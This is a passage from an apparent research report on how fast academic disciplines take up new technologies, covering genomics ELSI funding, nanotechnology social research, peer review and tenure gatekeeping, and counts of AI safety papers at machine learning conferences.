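In 1996 the law professor Lori Andrews resigned as chair of the programme's working group, complaining that Watson's successor, Francis Collins, was interfering in its budget and its public positions. Collins conceded only that the group's autonomy had to have some limits. After an outside review, the group dissolved, and its successors mainly advised on research grants. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb an independent critic or whether the group's policy work moved to other committees.

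Juengst replied to the critics that the programme worked as an "un-commission". An official commission writes a report and disbands, but grants can build a lasting community of experts who notice problems early and advise whoever needs them. Boyer and McEwen give two good examples.

In 1991 the programme invited proposals on screening people for the cystic fibrosis gene. It funded seven studies and brought the researchers together regularly. Their results informed an NIH conference in 1997, and two professional bodies of doctors based guidelines on its recommendations.

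The other example concerns stored tissue, which researchers had long used without asking the donors again, provided that no names were attached. ELSI scholars questioned this practice, and in 1995 a group of them, together with scientists and doctors, recommended that researchers should normally obtain fresh consent. Many geneticists objected that this would take time and money, but the recommendations became the foundation for many of today's procedures.

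The claims about legislation are harder to assess. Dolan and colleagues say ELSI research contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how employers and health insurers use genetic information. But Hanna notes that members of Congress were already worried about genetic discrimination when the genome project began, so the law might have passed without the research.

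These defenders also have a stake in how the programme is judged. Juengst, Boyer and McEwen all ran it, and it funds Dolan and colleagues' centre. Hanna was more critical, but she agreed that ELSI supported academic research well. A programme that fails to influence legislation may still help a discipline recognise a technology.

### Nanotechnology and the 2003 Act

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at scales of roughly one to 100 billionths of a metre, where materials can behave in unusual ways. American federal spending on it rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004. The government launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Schummer points out in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* that the initiative included money for social and ethical research from the beginning. Schummer thought officials had learned from the public rejection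 of genetically modified food and from the debates about the genome project.

Criticisms of ELSI also figured in the debate over nanotechnology. Langdon Winner, who studies the politics of technology, warned a congressional hearing in April 2003 against a "nano-ethics" programme that would have no connection with research or policy. Erik Fisher drew lessons from ELSI for nanotechnology in a 2005 paper. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) examined how Congress had responded in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law in December 2003 and authorised $3.7 billion over four years.

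The Act required the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while the technology was still in development. These included artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The Act provided for a research programme on these concerns, related activities at nanotechnology centres, and public discussions such as citizens' panels. Most unusually, it called for research on social concerns to be integrated with the technical research "insofar as possible". This allowed social research to influence what scientists developed, whereas ELSI had mostly studied genetics from outside the laboratory.

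Fisher and Mahajan saw a contradiction in the Act, because another clause called for private companies to deploy nanotechnology faster. In their reading, the social provisions could be either a new way of developing technology or a way to calm the public while development went ahead. The budget partly supported the sceptical reading. A House committee rejected an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% for social and ethical research, and the share in 2009 was only 2.7%.

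The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, paid for two national centres for social research on nanotechnology from September 2005 to August 2016. One was at Arizona State University and the other at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Mody (2008) wrote in *The larger world of nano* that the field had barely existed before 2003, but by 2008 it had a journal, a professional society and a presence in many nanotechnology research institutions.

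### What social scientists wrote and cited

Shapira, Youtie and Porter (2010) measured the resulting literature up to 2007 in *The Emergence of Social Science Research on Nanotechnology*. They combined articles from the social science and humanities indexes of Web of Science with others from Scopus and found 308, about one for every 1,300 of the more than 400,000 nanotechnology articles in science and engineering.

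About 200 of the 308 articles appeared from 2005 to 2007, compared with about 100 in all the years before. Government support for this research was growing at the time, which fits the idea that money sped up the response.

But the two national centres can't explain most of the increase, because they opened in September 2005 and an article published that year would normally have been under way before then. The increase may owe more to earlier NSF grants, the debate before the 2003 Act or the growth of nanotechnology itself. Fisher and Mahajan cite estimates that references to nanoscale research in scientific journals rose from about 3,500 in 1997 to 10,000 in 2002. Social scientists might have taken up the subject a few years after the scientists even without grants.

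Shapira, Youtie and Porter were mainly interested in what the articles cited. They expected social scientists to rely at first on scientists' accounts of a new technology and to build their own literature later. The early articles did draw heavily on scientists, engineers and visionaries. The most cited work was *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything. From 2005 the articles increasingly cited other social scientists, on nanotechnology and on wider questions.

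The change matters because a discipline may publish on a technology before it has evidence of its own. A philosopher who took Drexler's machines as a forecast would have been discussing the ethics of something that did not exist. The later articles could draw on surveys of public opinion and studies of governance, and only they show social scientists contributing knowledge that the engineers lacked.

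### A comparison with synthetic biology

Two of the three authors later compared these results with early social research on synthetic biology, in which scientists redesign organisms or build biological parts. They again used about 300 articles, this time published up to May 2014. They identified the authors these articles cited most often and mapped which of them appeared in the same reference lists.

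The maps had little in common. In the nanotechnology articles, the main groups of cited authors included scientific visionaries, scholars of public opinion, governance and ethics, and researchers who measured scientific output. The synthetic biology articles drew on a large group of biologists and engineers, and on overlapping groups in history, philosophy, law and ethics. Visionary scientists had less influence there, and work on economics and public opinion was scarce.

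The likely reason is that genomics had already created a community of ELSI researchers, many of whom worked in centres alongside doctors and biologists. When synthetic biology appeared, they could turn to it without building a new field. Scholars of nanotechnology had much less to build on. If this explanation is right, paying for research on one technology can prepare scholars for the next, though it may also lead them to ask the same questions again.

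The head start doesn't appear to have sped up publication. Seven years after the American initiative began, there were about 300 nanotechnology articles. In a broader search that began with 2004, social research on synthetic biology took about ten years to reach a similar number. But synthetic biology was a much smaller science, so 300 articles represented far more attention relative to its size. Neither starting date is certain enough to settle the comparison.

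### The Arizona centre and its network

Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, asked whether the Arizona centre helped connect scholars who studied nanotechnology. They ran a similar search covering 1990 to March 2013 and removed irrelevant results, such as papers on Tata's Nano car and Apple's iPod Nano, which left 1,760 publications.

They then mapped co-authorship among the 467 authors with at least two publications. Senior members of the centre made up 3% of these authors, its students and affiliates 16%, and people with no connection to it 81%. The senior members had an average of 7.3 co-authors in the network, compared with 2.0 for those outside the centre. They were also about 20 times as likely to lie on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people.

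Most of the co-authorship network was still sparse. Only about 0.5% of all possible pairs of authors had written together, and only 40% of authors belonged to a connected group. By 2013, more than seven years after the centres opened, these researchers had not formed the kind of large network that Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur found in mature scientific fields.

The study does not show that the Arizona centre caused the literature to grow. The centre's annual output in 2012–13 was more than two and a half times that of 2006, but the number of papers from outside the centre grew at a similar rate from a much larger base. Scholars outside the centre are not a true comparison group, because many of them may have had grants from NSF or European funders. Still, the growth in their output makes it unlikely that the centre was responsible for the growth of the whole field.

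The claim that the centre was unusually influential also depends on which count of its publications one uses. Youtie and colleagues say that it produced just over 10% of the publications and received 14% of the citations, almost a third more than its share would predict. But they link 292 publications to the centre, which would be 17% of the 1,760, and on that figure it received fewer citations than expected. The 10% figure may be right, because only 60% of the articles on the centre's own list appeared in the database, and 60% of 292 is about 10% of the total.

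The centre's own NSF grant paid for this research, and some of the authors worked for the centre. They nevertheless acknowledged that they could not establish a causal connection with certainty.

The evidence of contact with scientists is stronger. Articles in the physical and biological sciences accounted for 35% of the citations to the centre's work. Interviews also revealed effects that would not show up in citations. Some environmental scientists had framed their nanoparticle study around products that children were likely to eat, though their paper cited nothing from the centre. One interviewee in environmental science described a new concern with helping society but was unsure whether the centre had caused it.

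### Silos and scientists

Youtie and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Specificity and Engagement* (Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues, 2014), as showing that scholars had formed silos around particular topics and seldom worked across them. But that study examined the division between the scholars and the nanoscientists. It did not test who cited whom or who worked together, so it is weak evidence for silos among the scholars.

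Shumpert and colleagues read 91 works on the ethical, legal and social issues of nanotechnology, published from 2003 to 2010. About 64% treated nanotechnology as a single category. Another 26% mentioned several kinds without distinguishing between them, and only 10% connected a social concern with a particular material or technology. More than 81% did not examine any particular use. Some carbon nanotubes are much more toxic than others, so a warning about nanotechnology in general does little to help a chemist choose between them.

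They also interviewed 17 people doing basic research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Most said that social concerns did not arise in their own work and that others would deal with them as products moved towards the market. When asked directly, they usually named only one concern, such as health or public opinion. The sample came from one laboratory, and scientists closer to commercial products might have answered differently. But the interviews suggest that the integration Congress had asked for in 2003 had not reached these researchers.

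The literature did not become more specific as it grew. The share of works that treated nanotechnology as one category rose from 60% in the first group of publications to 74% in the last, although the last group contained only 23 works. The epidemic model implies that contact with active researchers draws others into a subject. Social scientists published steadily on nanotechnology, but much of their work gave nanoscientists little reason to take part.

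### Whether money brought recognition sooner

The internet attracted far more scholars than nanotechnology did, without a special fund of this kind. Rice's sociology database alone held 2,048 documents about the internet by 2003, while Shapira, Youtie and Porter found only 308 articles on nanotechnology across all the social sciences and humanities by 2007. The two counts covered different kinds of publication, but the gap is large. Sociologists could watch their students and neighbours use the internet, but nanotechnology was mostly hidden inside materials or still in the laboratory.

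Funding probably matters more when there is so little to observe. Boyer and McEwen recall that early ELSI projects on altering inherited genes seemed fanciful to some people. Those projects now inform debates about CRISPR, a technique that makes such changes much easier. Without grants, perhaps few scholars would have risked a year on a question their colleagues considered science fiction. This is the strongest argument for funding research early, though it rests on the recollections of people who ran the programme rather than a count of what unfunded scholars wrote.

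Neither programme appears to have made its technology a major subject in any discipline as a whole. Social research on nanotechnology averaged fewer than 70 articles a year from 2005 to 2007, spread across several disciplines that each publish thousands, so its share in any large one was almost certainly far below 1%. The genomics programme mainly produced a specialised community that drew on bioethics, law and health research and was supported by its own grants and centres. The money probably helped these small fields form sooner, but there is much less evidence that it changed what most sociologists, economists or political scientists considered worth studying.

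### After the funding ended

Frickel and Gross's theory implies that research shrinks when funding stops. The main ELSI programme doesn't provide a test of this, because NIH has never stopped funding it. The Department of Energy ended its own programme once the first human sequence was complete, but its grant holders could still apply to NIH.

Some scholars moved to other technologies. The department had paid Shumpert and colleagues' research group to study the human genome, and later funded the group's work on nanotechnology. European funders encouraged a similar change. They had supported research on the "ethical, legal and social aspects" of new technologies since 1994, and in the 2010s they shifted towards "responsible research and innovation", which covered many of the same topics. Scholars could keep their careers by following the funders, even if fewer people then studied the original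 technology.

The same thing may have happened after NSF stopped funding the two nanotechnology centres in August 2016. The Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies has since dropped nanoscience from its name. Erik Fisher, one of the Arizona researchers, held a post at the university's School for the Future of Innovation in Society when the network study appeared in 2019, so at least one researcher's career continued after the grant ended. Neither fact shows how much social research on nanotechnology continued.

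Youtie and colleagues' data end in March 2013, more than three years before the funding did, and no similar later count appears to exist. Repeating their search for later years would be fairly simple, because the original produced only about 3,500 records before duplicates and irrelevant papers were removed. It would be useful to compare authors who had depended on the centres with authors who had not. If only the first group stopped writing about nanotechnology after 2016, the grants had been sustaining the work. If both groups stopped at the same time, scholars had probably lost interest for other reasons.

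## Peer review, funding and hiring as causes of delay

Public money for social research on genetics and nanotechnology produced small specialist communities, while most sociologists and economists continued to work on other subjects. One possible reason is gatekeeping, the decisions by editors, reviewers, funders and hiring committees about which work to publish, fund or reward. Another is that most scholars never submitted any work on these technologies. Recruiting more open-minded reviewers could help with the first problem but not the second.

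Records of rejected work could distinguish between the two explanations, but most funders and journals keep them secret. The few studies that use such records mostly concern medicine and the natural sciences.

### Grant reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as judges and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges and applicants did not know each other's identities.

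The experiment assigned judges to proposals at random, so it could measure how a judge's expertise affected the scores. Judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a gap of about 0.9 points between the closest proposals and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. The judges who knew least about a subject were the most generous, even though researchers with unusual projects often blame reviewers who don't know the subject.

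A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical research. They ranked the proposals by this share, and their model put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one, a very large gap given the average score of 5.7. But a straight line describes the pattern badly, because scores at first rose with novelty and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

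This second result is only a correlation, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. Boudreau and colleagues based it on the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where they could adjust for applicants' publication records and each proposal's topic and layout. They acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have had poorer prospects. They also cite an estimate that applicants drop both the proposal and the line of research after between a third and a half of rejections. If reviewers are biased against novel work, some of it will therefore never be published, and a measure of delay based on published papers will miss it.

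*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for fundamental research from 2010 to 2014. The proposals covered every discipline, including law and the humanities. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 field-of-research codes and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The study converted their answers into a score, D, using a formula that ecologists use for biodiversity. A project in a single field scores 0, and an even mixture of very different fields scores close to 1. A project by biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

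The fitted equation for the probability of winning a grant, *p*, was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403D

This gives a success rate of 20.5% when D is 0 and 14.7% when D is 1, so the most interdisciplinary proposals were about 28% less likely to succeed than the least interdisciplinary ones. The difference remained after Bromham and colleagues adjusted for the university, the main field and the number of investigators, and it appeared in nearly every field.

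However, they had no independent measure of quality and did not establish the cause. Reviewers may have been unable to judge all the parts of a mixed proposal, or mixed proposals may have been less focused. Earlier evidence of disadvantage was also weaker than many academics assumed. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) notes that interviews and case studies gave a strong impression of disadvantage, but statistical studies had not robustly confirmed it. One review of Britain's 1996 research assessment found no evidence of systematic discrimination.

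If a philosopher applies alone to study AI and lists only philosophy codes, the project scores 0 for interdisciplinarity. The Australian result therefore concerns projects that mix disciplines, and provides little evidence about how a discipline treats a new subject that one of its own members proposes.

### Journals and novel papers

Novel research can also wait years for attention after publication. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied articles published in 2001 across all Web of Science disciplines. They called an article novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. According to their summary on the economics website VoxEU, they followed 1,056,936 articles for 14 years, and only 11% contained a new pair. They classed an article as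 highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field.

Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most-cited 1% in their field than comparable articles with no new pairs. In the first two years, though, they were less likely to be in that group, and their advantage became clear only in the fourth year. For moderately novel articles, this took at least nine years.

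The extra citations to novel articles came only from other fields. This makes it harder to tell from citations when a discipline recognised a technology. Computer scientists might cite a sociologist's paper on AI for a decade while sociologists ignored it, and the citation total would make sociology look receptive.

Highly novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals, with impact factors 18% lower on average. An impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive over a short period. Wang and his co-authors suspect that editors avoid novel work because it takes too long to attract citations. But they could see only published articles, so they could not tell whether editors at more prominent journals had rejected these papers or the researchers had never submitted them there.

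Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, used confidential review records to compare accepted and rejected manuscripts. They analysed 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submissions to 47 physical science journals. Like Wang and his co-authors, they measured novelty from pairs of journals in a manuscript's reference list, but they counted rare pairs as well as new ones. They also measured conventionality, meaning how common the typical pair in the list was. A manuscript can score highly on both if most of its references are standard and a few are surprising.

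Their results were the opposite of those in the grant studies. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. After adjustment for other differences, they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The advantage for conventional manuscripts was larger, at 19.9 points. A researcher would therefore do best to attach an unusual idea to a familiar body of work, which is close to what Hambrick and Chen recommended to the founders of new fields.

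Editors favoured novelty more than reviewers, who showed no strong preference overall. At *Cell*, among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel. *Cell* is unusual, however, because it is highly selective and was the only part of the sample where conventional papers fared worse.

The records also have a serious gap, because Teplitskiy and colleagues took most of their reference lists from published versions and could seldom score unpublished manuscripts. They lost about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions this way, and the physical science sample shrank from 44,350 manuscripts to 6,785, though missing references and incomplete databases account for part of that drop. If every journal had refused the most radical papers, those papers would be missing from the data, and editors would look more open-minded than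 they were. Teplitskiy and colleagues think severe bias is unlikely, because novelty still predicted acceptance when they checked a subset of *Cell* submissions using the original manuscripts, but that check covers only one journal.

### Why the results conflict

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing, from a model by Gross and Bergstrom. Reviewers initially doubt surprising ideas. Grant applicants have no results yet to overcome that doubt, whereas researchers submitting a finished paper do. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject an idea as a proposal and welcome it later as a paper.

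Selection by funders may produce the same pattern. If funders reject weak novel projects along with some good ones, the manuscripts that reach a journal will be the stronger ones. On either explanation, funders would hold back novel work more than journals do, mostly in disciplines where research is expensive. Philosophers and law professors can usually write an article without a grant.

The lower impact factors that Wang and colleagues found are also compatible with Teplitskiy and colleagues' result. A journal may accept more of the novel papers it receives even if researchers seldom submit such papers to the best-known journals.

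The grant and journal studies agree that work drawing on a wider range of fields fares worse. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that acceptance rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the range of journals a manuscript cited, relative to the length of its reference list. They cautiously link this to the results on interdisciplinary grants. The evidence that gatekeepers dislike mixtures of disciplines is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they dislike novelty.

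These methods measure whether a paper combines ideas in a new way, not whether its subject is new to the discipline. If a law professor writes her discipline's first article on who is liable when an AI system deceives a customer, but cites only law reviews, the article will score as unoriginal. An immunologist who borrows a statistical technique from ecology may score very highly while studying the same cells as before. A subject can also stay unwelcome in a discipline long after papers elsewhere have made its combinations of references common.

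*Not real or too soft?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about subject matter, reporting that software engineering researchers who did interdisciplinary work often had it judged out of scope or irrelevant to their field. This is an example of what Gieryn called boundary-work. An editor can think a paper is excellent and still reject it as out of scope, and none of the novelty scores would detect this.

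The researchers advised others to keep the paper narrow, spell out its value to software engineering, and choose a lead author from the journal's own field. A few suggested, somewhat cynically, becoming well established before trying. The researchers are not neutral judges of why an editor refused their papers, and how often this happens can't be determined from their accounts. Still, the accounts show that scholars learn to expect this treatment, which could affect what they attempt next.

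### The months between submission and publication

Even a welcome paper takes time to appear, and the wait differs between disciplines. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, recorded the dates printed on 2,700 articles in 135 journals, with 300 articles for each of nine groups of disciplines. These are some of the averages:

| Discipline | Months from submission to acceptance | Months from acceptance to publication | Total |
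|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

The delays in chemistry and economics differ by less than nine months. That difference could help explain the two-year gaps that Rice found in research on the internet, but it explains almost none of the variation in the adoption of AI methods, where some disciplines are decades behind others.

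Discipline is also a poor predictor of the time from submission to acceptance. It accounted for 12% of the variation, while differences between articles in the same journal accounted for 56%.

Björk and Solomon could count only the time each article spent at the journal that accepted it, so their averages leave out any time spent at journals that rejected it earlier. They also could use only journals that print submission dates, and two large publishers supplied more than half of the sample.

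Authors cause some of the delay, because they have to revise the paper between rounds of review. At three economics journals, a paper near the median spent roughly a year with its authors after submission and another year with editors and referees, according to *Development Impact*, a World Bank blog. Authors accounted for more than half of the variation in the total time, and editors for about a quarter.

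The Scholarly Kitchen's *Publishing Fast or Slow* (2024) reports that production, the stage between acceptance and publication, has since sped up, while mainstream publishers' review is as slow as it was ten years earlier. The acceptance-to-publication figures in the table are therefore probably too high for papers on large language models.

### One paper from idea to citation

A rough example shows how much of the delay gatekeepers control. Suppose a sociologist hears about a new technology, takes two years to decide to study it, and spends 18 months on research and writing. Review and publication of her paper then take the average times Björk and Solomon found for social science, rounded to whole months. Another sociologist reads the paper on publication, spends six months writing one that cites it, and waits as long as she did for review and publication. The times for choosing a topic,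 research and writing are guesses.

| Stage | Months | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | 24 | The author |
| Research and writing | 18 | The author, and any funder she needs |
| Submission to acceptance | 6 | Editors and reviewers, and the author during revisions |
| Acceptance to publication | 8 | The publisher |
| Publication to first citation | 20 | The citing author for 6, reviewers for 6, the publisher for 8 |

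The first citation arrives after 76 months. Editors and reviewers hold the two papers for at most 12 of those months, or 16%. If two journals had each kept the first paper for six months before rejecting it, the total would be 88 months and their share would rise to 27%. Posting a preprint on the day of submission would let the second sociologist start 14 months earlier, but would not shorten the three and a half years before submission.

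In this example, reviewers cause less delay than the author's own choice of topic. But this comparison understates the effect of gatekeepers, because they also influence that choice. If the sociologist expects journals to reject the paper or a hiring committee to ignore it, she may spend longer deciding or never write it, in which case it will not appear in any record of submissions.

### Careers and established scholars

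One way to detect this kind of deterrence is to see what happens to a field when a dominant figure dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title alludes to the remark by Planck that Kuhn took seriously. They compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived.

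After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Many of the newcomers came from other fields. Their papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Few of the scientists who died were in a position to control grants or journals, so they can't have kept many people out by rejecting their work. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader. Formal power still mattered in some cases, since fewer newcomers arrived where the scientist's close collaborators influenced funding or publication. The study therefore supports both explanations, but deterrence more strongly. However, it covers only established fields in the life sciences, and 8% is a modest change. A subject without leaders, as AI safety was in most disciplines, may lack newcomers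 for other reasons.

A field's size can have a similar effect even without a powerful individual. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. As fields grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received about 1.5% of the citations when the field produced 10,000 papers a year, and about 3.5% when it produced 50,000.

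Chu and Evans argue that researchers with too much to read fall back on well-known works, so new ideas rarely spread gradually from reader to reader, contrary to what the epidemic model assumes. If they are right, researchers in a large discipline could overlook a new subject even when their colleagues publish many papers on it. Their evidence is a correlation between the size of a field and the concentration of its citations, which other changes that accompany growth might explain.

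Interdisciplinary work also takes longer for reasons that no gatekeeper controls. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) argues that collaborators from different fields may disagree about methods before they submit anything, and that reviewers from different fields may then disagree about the result. Both disagreements slow publication, which does the most harm to junior scholars with a fixed number of years before a decision on a permanent post.

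The evidence on AI is consistent with such caution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering AI adoption patterns from big academic graph data*, compared AI use across career stages in 18 disciplines from 2006 onwards. Researchers late in their early careers or early in their middle careers used AI most, though the pattern varied by discipline. Researchers at this stage have often passed the most insecure years and still have decades to benefit from a new skill.

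Using AI as a method is less risky than studying it as a subject, because a biologist who trains a neural network is still plainly doing biology. The best age for taking up AI as a subject may well differ from the best age for adopting it as a method. Hiring is the least studied part of the problem. No comparable study appears to have tested whether hiring committees mark down candidates who work on a new technology.

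### Books, law reviews and promotion

Disciplines also differ in what scholars must publish to keep their jobs, and so in which gatekeepers matter. In many American history and literature departments, a junior professor needs a published book to win tenure, and a first book commonly takes most of the years before the tenure decision. A historian who started one in 2021 had no reason to expect ChatGPT, and would have put tenure at serious risk by abandoning the manuscript in 2023 to write about chatbots. Such rules can delay a discipline's work on a new technology for years, even if every editor in the field would welcome the subject.

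Peer review, funding and hiring delay books more than articles. A literary scholar can write an essay on a new technology between chapters of a book, so the first humanities articles may appear early while the first substantial studies arrive much later. Bibliometric databases miss many books, so their counts will include the essays more reliably than the books on which careers depend.

Unusually, students edit most American law reviews, and authors may submit an article to many of them at once. Almost everywhere else, an author has to wait for one journal to reject an article before submitting it to another. Björk and Solomon found no measurements of the delay at law reviews, but they note that several writers, including the judge Richard Posner, describe it as much shorter than in other fields.

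The students who edit American law reviews have no research of their own for a new subject to displace, and they may enjoy reading about a technology they already use. They also lack the expertise to judge many of the articles they receive, which may lead them to rely on an author's reputation. Still, if American law professors were slow to write about AI safety, the law reviews are unlikely to be the cause. The professors' own choice of topics and the decisions of those who make appointments are more plausible causes. This argument doesn't apply in countries where academics run the law journals and review articles themselves.

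Economics is nearly the opposite. *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2020) followed economists hired by 35 leading American departments and found that articles in five journals had a powerful influence on tenure. An economist who hopes for tenure at one of these departments must therefore satisfy a small group of editors, after the slowest review process in Björk and Solomon's data. This resembles Whitley's description of a discipline whose members depend heavily on one another's approval.

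Sociologists and political scientists fall between these cases, because departments differ in how they weigh books against articles. A sociologist in a department that values books can work on an unfashionable subject for years without submitting to a journal, if a publisher eventually takes the book. Social science is therefore too broad a category for predicting how gatekeepers will treat a new subject.

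### AI-written papers and crowded conferences

Since 2025, AI has put new strain on peer review by making papers much easier to produce. The clearest figures come from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Conferences matter more than journals in much of computer science, and a programme committee of researchers chooses the papers.

STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the 99-member committee for 2027 predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, more than double the 2026 total and about 17 per committee member.

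The committee's concern is that people can now use AI to make progress on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. It expects more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It adopted these rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers, and all submissions are public.
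- An author must record a talk explaining the work, normally 20 to 30 minutes long.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose substantial use.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers need not watch the talk, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rise to 1,665 happened despite these restrictions. It does not measure how many of the papers AI wrote, since specialists also use AI to finish good work faster. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that AI is more often producing, almost entirely by itself, papers comparable in quality to those at major conferences. He argues that the field should reconsider what its conferences, journals and online repositories are for.

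Other meetings face similar pressure. STOC's committee reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR responded by limiting each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

A law professor or philosopher who wants to reach AI researchers will usually be in that last group. One paper a year is enough for most of them, so the harm is probably small, but someone who advises several teams of computer scientists would have to choose between the teams. The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, limits authors to ten papers in its 2027 technical programme, but it helps that AAAI does not count papers in its tracks on AI alignment and social impact.

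Crowding could also change how reviewers decide. The judges in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment had 15 short proposals each and did not know who had written them. A reviewer who has more submissions to read and can see the authors' names may be tempted to trust authors with a record in the field, which would favour insiders. STOC had other reasons for publishing names, such as making authors stand behind their work and avoiding conflicts of interest. Its committee has not yet announced which papers it has accepted.

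These are all computer science meetings, and journals in law, sociology or philosophy may not see growth on this scale. If they do, their editors will have to take longer over each paper or reject more papers without sending them to reviewers. Editors at this stage often have only a few minutes to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, and they are most likely to reject papers on subjects new to the discipline.

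## How much AI safety research academics publish, and who works with whom

AI safety research is easiest to count at the same crowded computer science conferences. Three of the largest are ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Together they accepted nine AI safety papers in 2019. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999.

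### Three machine learning conferences

Those figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class was fairly narrow, covering misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. Most work on making ordinary models dependable went into the second class.

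| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share has risen every year since 2021, and three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. The share rose most steeply in 2024, when it nearly tripled. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which probably explains much of the jump.

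Silva found almost the same growth at ten conferences, from 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, the year safety papers overtook ethics papers. This is only limited confirmation, because both counts used DeepSeek language models and nearly identical definitions, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers. A second model from another developer agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep as safety or ethics. A human reader checked 30 cases where the two models disagreed and sided with the second model in 18, each time because the first had kept a paper it should have excluded. A stricter second reading then removed nearly a third of the safety papers, which should have caught many of these mistakes.

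Both counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, so they miss a good deal of safety research. They may also include some ordinary product research. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 457 are about alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Chatbot developers need this training for commercial reasons, so more research on large language models would have raised the safety count even if nobody had become more worried about the risks.

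### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The people who compiled the three-conference data also searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for signs of who was behind it. They looked for matches to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which included the safety work of companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model checked each match.

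In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a good comparison, but about 600 papers had a tie over the whole period, so the share before 2026 was roughly a third. The number of papers with no known tie rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026.

The compilers estimated that their search missed about a tenth of the ties. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to 17% or 18%. A more serious weakness is that the compilers could find only organisations on their list, so papers from a new safety group they had overlooked would look like the work of outsiders.

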